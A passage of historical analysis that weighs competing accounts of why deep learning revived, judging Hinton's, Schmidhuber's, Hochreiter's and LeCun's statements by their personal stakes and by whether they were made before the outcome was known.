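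All of these people have a personal stake in the answer. If only hardware and data were missing, most of the credit for the revival belongs to those who had the algorithms first, including Hinton for the 1986 backpropagation paper and Schmidhuber for his group's work in the 1990s. If a method was missing, the credit goes to whoever supplied it, including Hinton and Bengio for pretraining, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber for long time lags. Even Schmidhuber's caution about faster computers partly serves his own interest, because the same list describes LSTM as unaffected by the problem. Hinton's admission about the initial weights is stronger evidence, because he and his colleagues could have corrected that mistake on the computers they had.

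Statements made before the outcome was known are also more reliable than later recollections. In 1991, Hochreiter complained about limited computing time, but he blamed the long training times mainly on the exponential dependence between weights and proposed a different network. By 2006, hardware had improved for another 15 years. In his slides from that year, LeCun credited "Machine Learning" and "Moore's Law", in that order, with bringing research on computer vision and biological vision back together. He considered larger networks better, and his convolutional networks were outperforming the alternatives. Even so, he answered "NO!" to the question of whether backpropagation could handle "lots of layers" and listed the vanishing gradient among the unsolved problems.
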